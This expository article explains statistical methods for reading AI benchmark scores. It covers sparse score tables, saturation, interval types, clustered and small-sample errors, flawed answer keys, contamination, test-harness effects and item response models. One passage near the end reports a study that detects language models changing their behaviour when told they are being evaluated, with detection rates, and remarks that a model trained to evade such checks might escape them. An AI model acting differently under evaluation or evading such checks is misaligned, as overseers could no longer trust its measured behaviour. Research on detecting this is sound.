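# Statistical methods for measuring and forecasting AI capability across domains

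## What is measured, and the statistics needed to read it

Measuring AI capability means using test results to infer what an AI system can do. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to answer questions, write software and, in many cases, interpret images. Developers and outside researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. This testing has become a large undertaking. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, count 40 language benchmarks in the release report for Qwen3.5 and 43 in the one for Kimi K2.5, and developers run the same tests many more times before a release.

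People who read these scores generally want to know how capable a model is, which domains it is strong in (such as coding, mathematics or vision), or when models will reach a given level, such as 90% on a coding benchmark. Psychologists, machine-learning researchers and forecasters have all contributed methods for answering these questions, and nearly all the methods start from the same kind of data.

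### The table of models by benchmarks

The raw data form a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The invented table below has four models, released a year apart, and one benchmark for each of three domains. A dash means nobody published a score.

| Model | Released | Coding | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2023 | 20% | 62% | 40% |
| B | January 2024 | 35% | 84% | – |
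| C | January 2025 | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| D | January 2026 | 75% | – | 60% |

Model D beats model C by 25 points in coding and by 5 in vision. On these two benchmarks, the only ones they share, D averages 67.5% and C 52.5%. If we instead average each model's whole row, they are nearly tied, with D at 67.5% and C at 67.0%. This is because C's average is raised by its score in mathematics, the easy column, where D has no score.

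Real tables have far more missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found public scores for 4,493 of the 59,408 possible pairings of 188 models with 316 benchmarks, or 7.6%. After they merged near-duplicates and dropped models and benchmarks with few results, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, and scores still filled only 23.3% of the cells. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible total.

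Scores are also not missing at random. Popular models tend to have scores on popular benchmarks, and which benchmarks are popular changes over time. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the two benchmarks on which the Indian models under review did best. These tests may have become too easy to be worth running, but a developer can also omit a test because of cost or marketing. An old model and a new one may therefore have no benchmark in common, in which case their raw scores can't be compared directly.

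Even when two models both have scores on the same task, comparing them can be misleading, because the scores may be based on largely different questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes a model's true score, over all the questions in a task, from its sample score, over only the questions for which its answers were recorded.

### Why a score is not a capability

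Even if the table were complete and every figure in it exact, Model C's 96% would measure its performance on only one list of mathematics problems. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users and policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file taxes or teach children, and that researchers often report the score as if it settled the matter. A score may not settle it, for several reasons. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The answer key may contain mistakes, and a developer may publish only its favorable results. Superficial changes to a question, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, can also change a model's score substantially.

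Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue more generally that a score is evidence, and that inferring capability from it requires a theory of what being capable means. Their example is MMLU-Pro, a test of general understanding and reasoning in which a single question may require factual recall, command of language and more than one kind of reasoning. If a model gains five points, the total alone does not show which of those abilities improved. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies that definition to language-model benchmarks.

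Kearns hopes that the flaws in individual mathematics benchmarks will average out when many are used. This works for flaws that are independent. If contamination raises scores on every popular mathematics benchmark, averaging ten of them won't remove the increase.

### Five statistical ideas

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a researcher assumes in order to explain the scores. For instance, Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting and 1.60 for the original GPT-4, on a scale whose zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense language puzzles. The figure of 2.65 is the value that brings their formula's predictions closest to GPT-5's scores on many different tests.

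Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (perfectly opposed) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfectly aligned). In the invented table, coding and vision scores have a correlation of 0.97 across models A, C and D. This is weak evidence that the two abilities are related, because with only three models, scores for two unrelated abilities would have a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven.

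A regression line is the straight line that best fits a set of points, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to them. For the four coding scores, the line rises by 18 points a year and stands at 72% in January 2026, three points below model D's actual score. Extended forward, it reaches 90% in January 2027. The estimated date at which a measure reaches a stated threshold is called a crossing date. By January 2028, the extended line reaches 108%, which is above the maximum possible score of 100%.

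The logistic curve removes that absurdity. It is an S-shaped curve that turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1, by the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If x is a model's ability minus the difficulty of the test, then a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, one that is a unit better scores 73%, one that is three units better 95%, and one that is four units better 98%. Ho and colleagues use this curve with one addition, a slope α for each benchmark:

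score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. In practice, the curve may start above zero. Epoch AI, where most of those researchers work, points out that blind guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions gives a score of 25%.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by recomputing a result on many resamples of the data, so it needs no formula for the error. For example, if Model D answered 75 of 100 coding items correctly, a researcher would draw 100 items at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and record the share correct. After the researcher does this several thousand times, the middle 95% of the results run from about 66% to 83%.

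### Saturation

The logistic curve also shows why old benchmarks stop being useful. A one-unit increase in ability raises a model's score by 23 points if it starts at 50%, but by only 3 points if it starts at 95%. Near the top, even large differences in ability produce score differences that are hard to distinguish from chance variation. At the bottom, two models of very unequal ability can both score 0% on a test that is far too hard for them.

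Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level the benchmark allows in practice. That level can be below 100%, because a model that answers every question correctly still loses marks where the answer key is wrong. If the top models all score about the same but at, say, 40%, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again.

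The study measures how crowded the top scores are by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, the typical size of its chance variation. It converts this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which is near 1 when chance could easily account for the gap. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the study classes as high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the difference is not statistically significant in a sample of this size.

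The count of 29 depends heavily on one technical choice. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of items, instead of the number itself, so that huge test sets do not dominate the results. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth best scores 93%, the index is 0.93 with an effective 20 items, which is in their highest band. With all 400 items it is 0.24, in the band they call low. When they used full item counts in a sensitivity check, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the headline claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, whatever that score is, so it cannot by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation.

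Saturation is not always a defect. If a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined skill, models that score near the ceiling may have mastered it. But saturation makes progress harder to track over years, because scores level off while the models may still be improving, and the next benchmark starts a new series with different models.

### Confidence, credible and prediction intervals

Researchers attach an interval to an estimate to show how far chance may have moved it. They use different kinds of interval to answer different questions about the same data. Model D, which got 75 of 100 coding items correct, can again serve as an example, and we treat the items as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones.

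The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 8.5 points, on either side of 75%, so it runs from 66.5% to 83.5%. If researchers repeatedly drew 100 fresh items and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would cover the true value. This does not mean that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between 66.5% and 83.5%, an interpretation that *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* lists among the most common misreadings.

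*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) uses a deliberately silly example to show why a procedure's coverage rate should not be read as the probability that a particular interval contains the true value. Two observations are drawn from a population. If the first is larger, the interval contains all numbers; otherwise it contains none. This procedure covers the true mean half the time, so it yields a valid 50% confidence interval, yet anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether it contains the mean.

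A credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability, but calculating it requires an assumption about which values were plausible beforehand. The tutorial *Navigating the Bayes maze* describes the result as a combination of prior information and data. A researcher who starts by treating every value from 0% to 100% as equally plausible gets a 95% credible interval for model D of roughly 66% to 82%, which is almost the same as the confidence interval. Another researcher, who has seen similar models score about 60% and gives that experience the weight of 100 earlier items, gets an interval of about 61% to 74%. The two researchers would nearly agree if they had thousands of items, but forecasters normally have only a handful of data points, so the prior assumption can determine the result.

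A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, such as model D's score on 100 new items from the same pool. Chance affects both the old score and the new one, so their variances add and the interval widens to 63–87%. Contini, Spence and Stanley (2024), in *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means*, do the same calculation for a blood test. A first sample of 100 people has a mean of 80 and a variance of 225. For the mean of a later sample of 200 people, the standard error of prediction is the square root of 225/100 + 225/200, or 1.84, which gives a 95% prediction interval of 76.35 to 83.65. The confidence interval for the population mean would be narrower, about 77 to 83.

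For one further person, by contrast, the formula in *Confidence, prediction, and tolerance in linear mixed models* gives a range of about 50 to 110 when the first sample has 100 people. The formula multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 1/n), where n is the size of the first sample. A larger first sample would hardly narrow the range, because individuals differ even when we know the average precisely.

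Forecasters of AI face this last case, since the next leading model is a single observation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of leading models grows by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That interval is for the slope of the trend, and a range for one model's score in 2028 would have to be wider.

### Random and systematic error

All of these intervals describe random error, which varies from one draw to the next and averages out. Classical test theory, the oldest model in psychological testing, includes only this kind of error, so the observed score equals the true score plus an error that averages zero. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems violate this assumption. They add separate terms for the wording of a question, for settings such as the randomness of a model's word choice, and for context such as its standing instructions. Each of these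 can shift scores in the same direction throughout a test.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos, drawing on earlier work, put the variation between repeated runs with identical prompts at 1 to 3 points, and the shift between test harnesses (the software that poses the questions and marks the answers) at more than 5 points in some cases. If model D had answered 7,500 of 10,000 items correctly, its confidence interval would shrink to less than a point on either side, but a 5-point shift from the harness would be just as large and the interval would not include it. On the invented coding trend of 18 points a year, a shift of that size in every score moves the crossing date by more than three months. Contini and colleagues similarly warn that the width of the interval for their blood test reflects only random sampling, not laboratory error.

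What counts as random error depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed list of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. If model D gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 75% and needs no interval. The range of 66.5% to 83.5% applies only to its generalized accuracy. NIST's summary, *New Report*, adds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

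### Which study design answers which question

Researchers have developed a range of study designs, and each bears mainly on one of the questions about ability, domains and dates.

| Study design | What it can answer |
|---|---|
| One model tested repeatedly | How far chance affects a single score |
| Many models answering the same items | How able each model is, and how hard each item is |
| Many models on many benchmarks | How many distinct abilities the scores reflect, usually by factor analysis, a search for the few latent variables behind many correlations |
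| Grouping of tasks or models | Which tasks, or which models, resemble one another |
| Scales taken from psychology | In which human abilities a model is strong or weak |
| Comparison with human working time | How long a task a model can complete at a stated success rate, its time horizon |
| Scores over time | When a trend will reach a threshold |
| Forecasts checked against outcomes | How far such dates deserve trust |

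## One model tested repeatedly: the error in a single score

If a model answers 80 of 100 items correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100), or 4 points, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% plus or minus 7.8 points. Halving that margin to 3.9 points would take 400 items, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) urged developers to publish margins of error, which they rarely did at the time. Miller, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, wants the interval to describe generalized accuracy, not just accuracy on the fixed list of questions. Most of the advice concerns cases where the simple formula is wrong or wasteful. Later researchers have kept its main points but found that some of the recommended formulas fail on small benchmarks and on those built from few sources.

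### Items that share a source

The simple formula assumes that every item brings independent information. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, poses 250 problems in ten languages each, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in the others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such cases:

clustered SE² = simple SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different items from the same group, where sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. A product is positive when the model does better than average on both items or worse on both, so agreement within groups widens the interval. For an Anthropic model on MGSM, the standard error rises from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions are about as informative as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard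 error is 3.05 times the simple one.

This correction works badly when a test contains few groups, because it uses those groups to estimate how much groups differ in general. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. Qiu fixed the test length at 100 problems, varied the number of templates, and drew 1,000 tests for each number, using one small mathematics model. The standard deviation of the score across tests was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10. The simple interval was about equally wide in both cases, so the share of intervals that covered the true score fell from 99% to 51%. Resampling whole templates, the bootstrap counterpart of clustered standard errors, raised coverage only to 85%.

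Qiu found a worse failure on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source repositories. When all 40 tasks in a test came from one repository, the resampling interval never covered the model's score on the full benchmark, because one repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

Qiu takes that information from earlier results. If a test has m items per source, and items from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Pilot data for GSM-Symbolic gave a ρ of 0.74, so with ten variants per template the factor is 2.77. This turns a simple standard error of 3.4 points into 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. The widened intervals covered the true score 93–98% of the time. Coverage with 10 templates was only 76% under a more lenient scoring rule, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts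 succeeds.

### Several answers to the same item

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run of the same test can give a different score. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between items + average variance within an item) / n

The variance of a score comes partly from differences in the model's chance of success from item to item, and partly from variation in its answers to the same item. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between items is 1/12 and the average variance within an item is 1/6. Asking each question K times and averaging the answers reduces the within-item variance to 1/(6K). On a 100-item test with this spread, the standard error is 5.0 points with one answer per item and 3.5 points with four, and more repeats cannot reduce it below 2.9 points.

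Repeated answers to one item must count together as one observation. Treating 400 answers to 100 items as 400 separate items would give a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 3.5.

If the model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, the evaluator can instead read off the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which removes the second part of the variance. This does not work for models that reason at length before answering.

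Miller advises against setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero to avoid repeated runs. On a true-or-false question, a model with a 60% chance of being right would then always be right, and one with a 40% chance would always be wrong. This removes the variation between answers, but in the evenly spread example it triples the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for one ordinary run, and repeats can no longer reduce it. The average score can also change, for example from 67% to 75% if the chances of success range evenly from 1/3 to 1.

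### Two models on the same items

Now suppose that a second model scores 75% on the same 100 items. If we treat the two scores as separate samples, their variances add, the standard error of the difference is 5.9 points, and the first model's lead is 5 points plus or minus 11.6. But this calculation ignores the fact that both models faced the same questions. Their item-by-item results might look like this:

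| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 72 | 8 |
| First model wrong | 3 | 17 |

The variance of a difference between two quantities A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how far the two rise and fall together. For right-or-wrong items, it equals the share that both models got right minus the product of their scores, here 0.72 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.12. The two variances are 0.16 and 0.1875, so the variance per item is 0.3475 without the covariance and 0.1075 with it. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.3 points, and the lead becomes 5 points plus or minus 6.4.

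Pairing narrows the interval because a hard item lowers both scores and an easy one raises both, and these shared effects cancel in the difference. If the items one model missed were unrelated to those the other missed, the covariance would be zero and pairing would not narrow the interval. In this example the interval still includes zero, so the first model may not be better. With 400 items and the same pattern of answers, the margin would be 3.2 points and the lead would be statistically significant.

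Pairing cannot cancel the randomness in each model's own answers, because that randomness is independent between models. It therefore works best with repeated sampling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the combination reduced noise by a factor of three to six in one set of comparisons. Pairing requires item-by-item results, so an analyst who has only two published averages must use the wider interval.

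### How many items a comparison needs

Miller also gives a formula for the number of independent items needed to detect a difference δ between two models:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

V is the variance of the paired difference on one item. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With V = 1/9 and δ = 3 percentage points, the test needs 969 questions. Miller therefore suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

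That figure applies only when the answers have no randomness. If the models' chances of success are evenly spread, as in the earlier example, and each model answers every item once, V rises to 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6, or 4/9, and the test needs about 3,900 items. With ten answers per item, it would need about 1,260. V can be small even with single answers if the models agree closely, as the two in the table do, so developers should estimate V from earlier results.

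The same formula gives the smallest difference that an existing benchmark can reliably detect. Miller calculates that, with 198 items, going from one answer per item to ten lowers this difference from about 13 points to 7.5. With 43 items, one answer per item and the same assumptions, it would be about 28 points.

### Small benchmarks and scores near 100%

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, has 43 problems. If a model solved 42 of them, its score would be 97.7% and the usual formula would give an interval of about 93% to 102%, even though no score can exceed 100%. If a model solved all 43, the interval would have zero width, as if the model's ability were known exactly.

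The usual formula is a normal approximation: it assumes that scores from repeated tests would follow a symmetrical bell curve, with a spread calculated from the observed score. Near 100% the curve is lopsided and the calculated spread is too small. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, replaces the observed score in the standard error with each possible true value θ, and keeps every θ for which

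|observed score − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

A true value of 88% is just compatible with a score of 42 out of 43, because the observed score is 9.7 points higher, or about 1.96 standard errors if the standard error is calculated at 88%. The 95% interval runs from about 88% to 99.6%. For a perfect score on 43 items, it would run from about 92% to 100%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that evaluators should stop using the normal approximation on small benchmarks. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this approximation for large samples. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items for models whose true ability they knew. Even with 100 items, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it too rarely, while Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to 95%.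 On two real tests, one with 20 tool-use questions and one with 15 competition mathematics problems, the normal approximation produced some intervals with zero width and others that extended beyond the possible range of scores.

The simplest Bayesian method starts with all true scores equally plausible, as in the first credible interval for model D. After c correct and w wrong answers, the updated belief follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + c and 1 + w. For 42 correct out of 43, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 88.0% to 99.4%, which is almost the same as the Wilson interval. The Bayesian approach is more useful in complicated cases, such as when items come in groups. For these, Bowyer and colleagues give each group its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate, and only this method, of those they tried, had the right coverage at all sample sizes. The Bayesian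 approach also directly gives the probability that one model is better than another. For scores of 80 and 75 out of 100, treated as separate samples, that probability is about 80%.

These simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian intervals. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true abilities evenly from 0% to 100%, which matches the Bayesian analysis's starting assumption and so guarantees correct coverage on average. When they drew abilities from other distributions, Bayesian coverage was generally still no worse than that of the normal formula. The case against the normal formula is strong for tests of a few dozen items and for scores near 0% or 100%. With 100 items and a mid-range score, the choice of method makes little difference, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal formula for benchmarks with thousands of items.

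Published intervals may understate the error by more than these simulations suggest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40–60% too small. If that applied to the score of 80 out of 100, the true margin would be 13 to 20 points instead of 7.8.

### Wrong answer keys

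No interval of this kind accounts for grading errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a model's code must pass every hidden software test to be marked correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common flaw was a test that required details that the task description left out. In one case, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", a name missing from the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

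OpenAI chose these tasks because models often failed them, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solved every task except the flawed ones would have scored 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, with a sampling margin of 3.4 points.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a human-supervised automated pipeline classified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers classified 249 as broken. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so they could have missed other broken tasks.

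Some tasks in SWE-bench Pro raise scores because their tests are too weak to catch incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the pipeline did so in 4.1%. The best models had reached 80.3%, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, at least a tenth of all tasks were both broken and passed. Correcting the scores would therefore take more than adding back the points that models unfairly lost.

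Expert-written mathematics problems have had similar errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final figure at 42%. Epoch repaired 135 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, it repaired 12 of the original 50 and removed 7.

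Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post and so a weak source, reports that the correction raised all models' scores but left their ranking largely unchanged. If so, most earlier comparisons between models still hold, but forecasts of when models would reach a particular score need to be redone.

### Leaked items

Contamination of the training data usually raises scores. OpenAI first suspected it on SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One task required an "edit_only" parameter that its description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced the parameter.

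OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original solution or wording from the task description, so they had seen some of the benchmark. Gemini did this from a task's identification number alone. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, but it did not estimate how many points this exposure adds to a score.

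Researchers can look for such an effect by comparing items that a developer could have seen with items it could not. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld, which is the opposite of the pattern a leak would have produced.

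Epoch calls the difference statistically insignificant, but with so few problems, whether it is significant depends on the test. The normal formula gives a difference of 30 points plus or minus 27, which excludes zero. Fisher's exact test, which is cautious with small samples, gives a probability of about 7% for a result at least this unlikely if access had no effect. The comparison is too imprecise to rule out a modest leak, and the two sets of problems may also have differed in difficulty.

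### Changes of test harness

A score also depends on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and it scores a model on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model under two harnesses, at several settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
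|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two setups differ in what the model retains between moves. Under the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning and condenses long histories into summaries. Astra scored 34 points higher with these features and no extra reasoning effort than it did without them at maximum effort.

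OpenAI had tested the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with both enabled. Under the official harness, the model lost its reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, it also lost the record of its oldest moves. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its products use. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's own later runs show the same effect.

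Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the tools its developer built for it. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. With both models on the standard harness, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92.

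## Many models answering the same items: item response models and capability indices

Percentage scores from two models are hard to compare when the models answered different questions. If many models answer overlapping sets of items, researchers can jointly estimate each model's ability and each item's difficulty. They do this with item response models, which come from educational testing, where students often take different exams.

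### The one-parameter model

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose a model's odds on an item equal the model's strength divided by the item's resistance. A model of strength 6 then has odds of 3, or a 75% chance, on an item of resistance 2, and odds of 1, or a 50% chance, on an item of resistance 6.

If we write the strength as e^θ and the resistance as e^b, the odds become e^(θ − b). A chance equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, which gives

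P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

This is the same logistic curve, applied to a single item. Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Psychologists call this curve the one-parameter model because difficulty is each item's only parameter. Elo ratings in chess use the same form, with an opponent's strength in place of an item's difficulty.

Now suppose that model P correctly answers 60 of 100 items of difficulty −1, and model Q correctly answers 60 of 100 items of difficulty +1. A 60% success rate means odds of 1.5, whose natural logarithm is 0.41. Each model's ability is therefore 0.41 above the difficulty of its items, which puts P at −0.59 and Q at 1.41. P's expected score on Q's items is only 17%.

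P's and Q's results alone cannot determine how hard the two sets are, because the results fit equally well if the two models are equally able and the two sets equally hard. The difference in difficulty can be estimated if a third model, R, answers both sets. If R scores 73% on the first set and 27% on the second, its log odds of a correct answer are about +1 and −1, so the second set must be two units harder, whatever R's ability is. In practice, software searches for the abilities and difficulties that make all the recorded answers most probable.

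### Items that separate models more sharply

Some items separate strong models from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination, a, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time if a is 2 and 62% if a is 0.5.

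Under the two-parameter model, two AI models can answer the same number of items correctly on the same test and still receive different ability estimates. Suppose a test has 20 items of difficulty 0, ten with high discrimination (a = 2) and ten with low discrimination (a = 0.5). Model S answers 8 high-discrimination items and 4 low-discrimination items correctly, while model T answers 4 and 8. The one-parameter model estimates both abilities at 0.41. The two-parameter model weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination, so S's total is 18 and T's is 12. It then finds the ability at which the expected total equals the observed total, which is 0.57 for S and −0.05 for T.

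In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the two-parameter model to answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the one-parameter model on all eight. Adding parameters for lucky guesses and careless slips brought almost no benefit.

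A sample of 192 models is small for this kind of model, since human test data often cover thousands of people. If every strong model happens to get an item right and every weak one gets it wrong, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the item's estimated discrimination grows without limit. To test for this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and fitted each separately. The 25 most discriminating items in one half of the AdvBench data kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. They kept 68% when the fit included a mild preference for moderate values. Item parameters fitted to a few dozen models without such a preference are therefore not very reliable.

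### Shorter tests and suspicious answers

The two-parameter model also shows how much each item contributes to an ability estimate. An item's information is a²P(1 − P), and the standard error of the estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items with a = 1 and difficulty equal to a model's ability give a standard error of 0.20. If the model's ability is three units above their difficulty, the standard error is 0.47, because the model gets nearly every item right and each answer adds little information.

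Benchmark designers therefore face a trade-off, which *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates with a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to differences between models near that level but detects few differences elsewhere. Spreading out the difficulties lets the test cover a wider range of models, but leaves few questions suited to each.

An adaptive test avoids much of this waste by choosing each item to suit the current estimate of the model's ability. With about ten items chosen this way, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated scores on three of their eight benchmarks with 18–34% less error than with ten random items. The advantage shrinks as tests grow, and at 50 items random selection was as good or better on five of the eight.

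They also used the fitted model to look for tests on which a model had changed its behavior. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score looks normal. They tested this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious, either throughout a test or only on some items. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary runs, the pattern check caught at least 90% of the changes that affected only some items. It caught only 35% of those that affected the whole test, which resemble the answers of a model with a different ability. Comparing each model with its own earlier ability estimate caught 84% of the whole-test changes. These models were following instructions, and a model trained to evade such checks might be harder to catch.

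A single ability can't describe these safety results. Models that refused more harmful requests on two of the benchmarks generally did worse on a third, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Developers often publish only a percentage for each benchmark, without the item-by-item answers. Ho and colleagues therefore treat a whole benchmark as one large item, using the earlier formula, score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is the logistic curve. The slope α now depends largely on how much the items vary in difficulty. If half of a benchmark's items have difficulty −2 and half have +2, a model one unit above the midpoint scores 61%, compared with 73% if every item is at the midpoint.

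Their scores fill only a fifth of the possible table, but two models that share no benchmark can be linked through other models that took some of the tests of each, as model R linked P and Q. For example, models released between an early model and a recent one link the two. To strengthen these links, the researchers dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

Fitting starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. An algorithm then adjusts them all together to minimize the loss, which is the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores plus a small penalty on large parameter values.

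The scores alone cannot determine the scale. A capability of 3, a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1 predict a score of 73%. The values 13, 12 and 1 predict the same score, and so do 30, 20 and 0.1. Adding a constant to every capability and difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged, as does multiplying them all by ten and dividing every slope by ten. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that benchmark, GPT-4's capability of 1.60 corresponds to a predicted score of 83%, and GPT-5's 2.65 to 93%. Choosing a different benchmark as the anchor changed the estimates only slightly.

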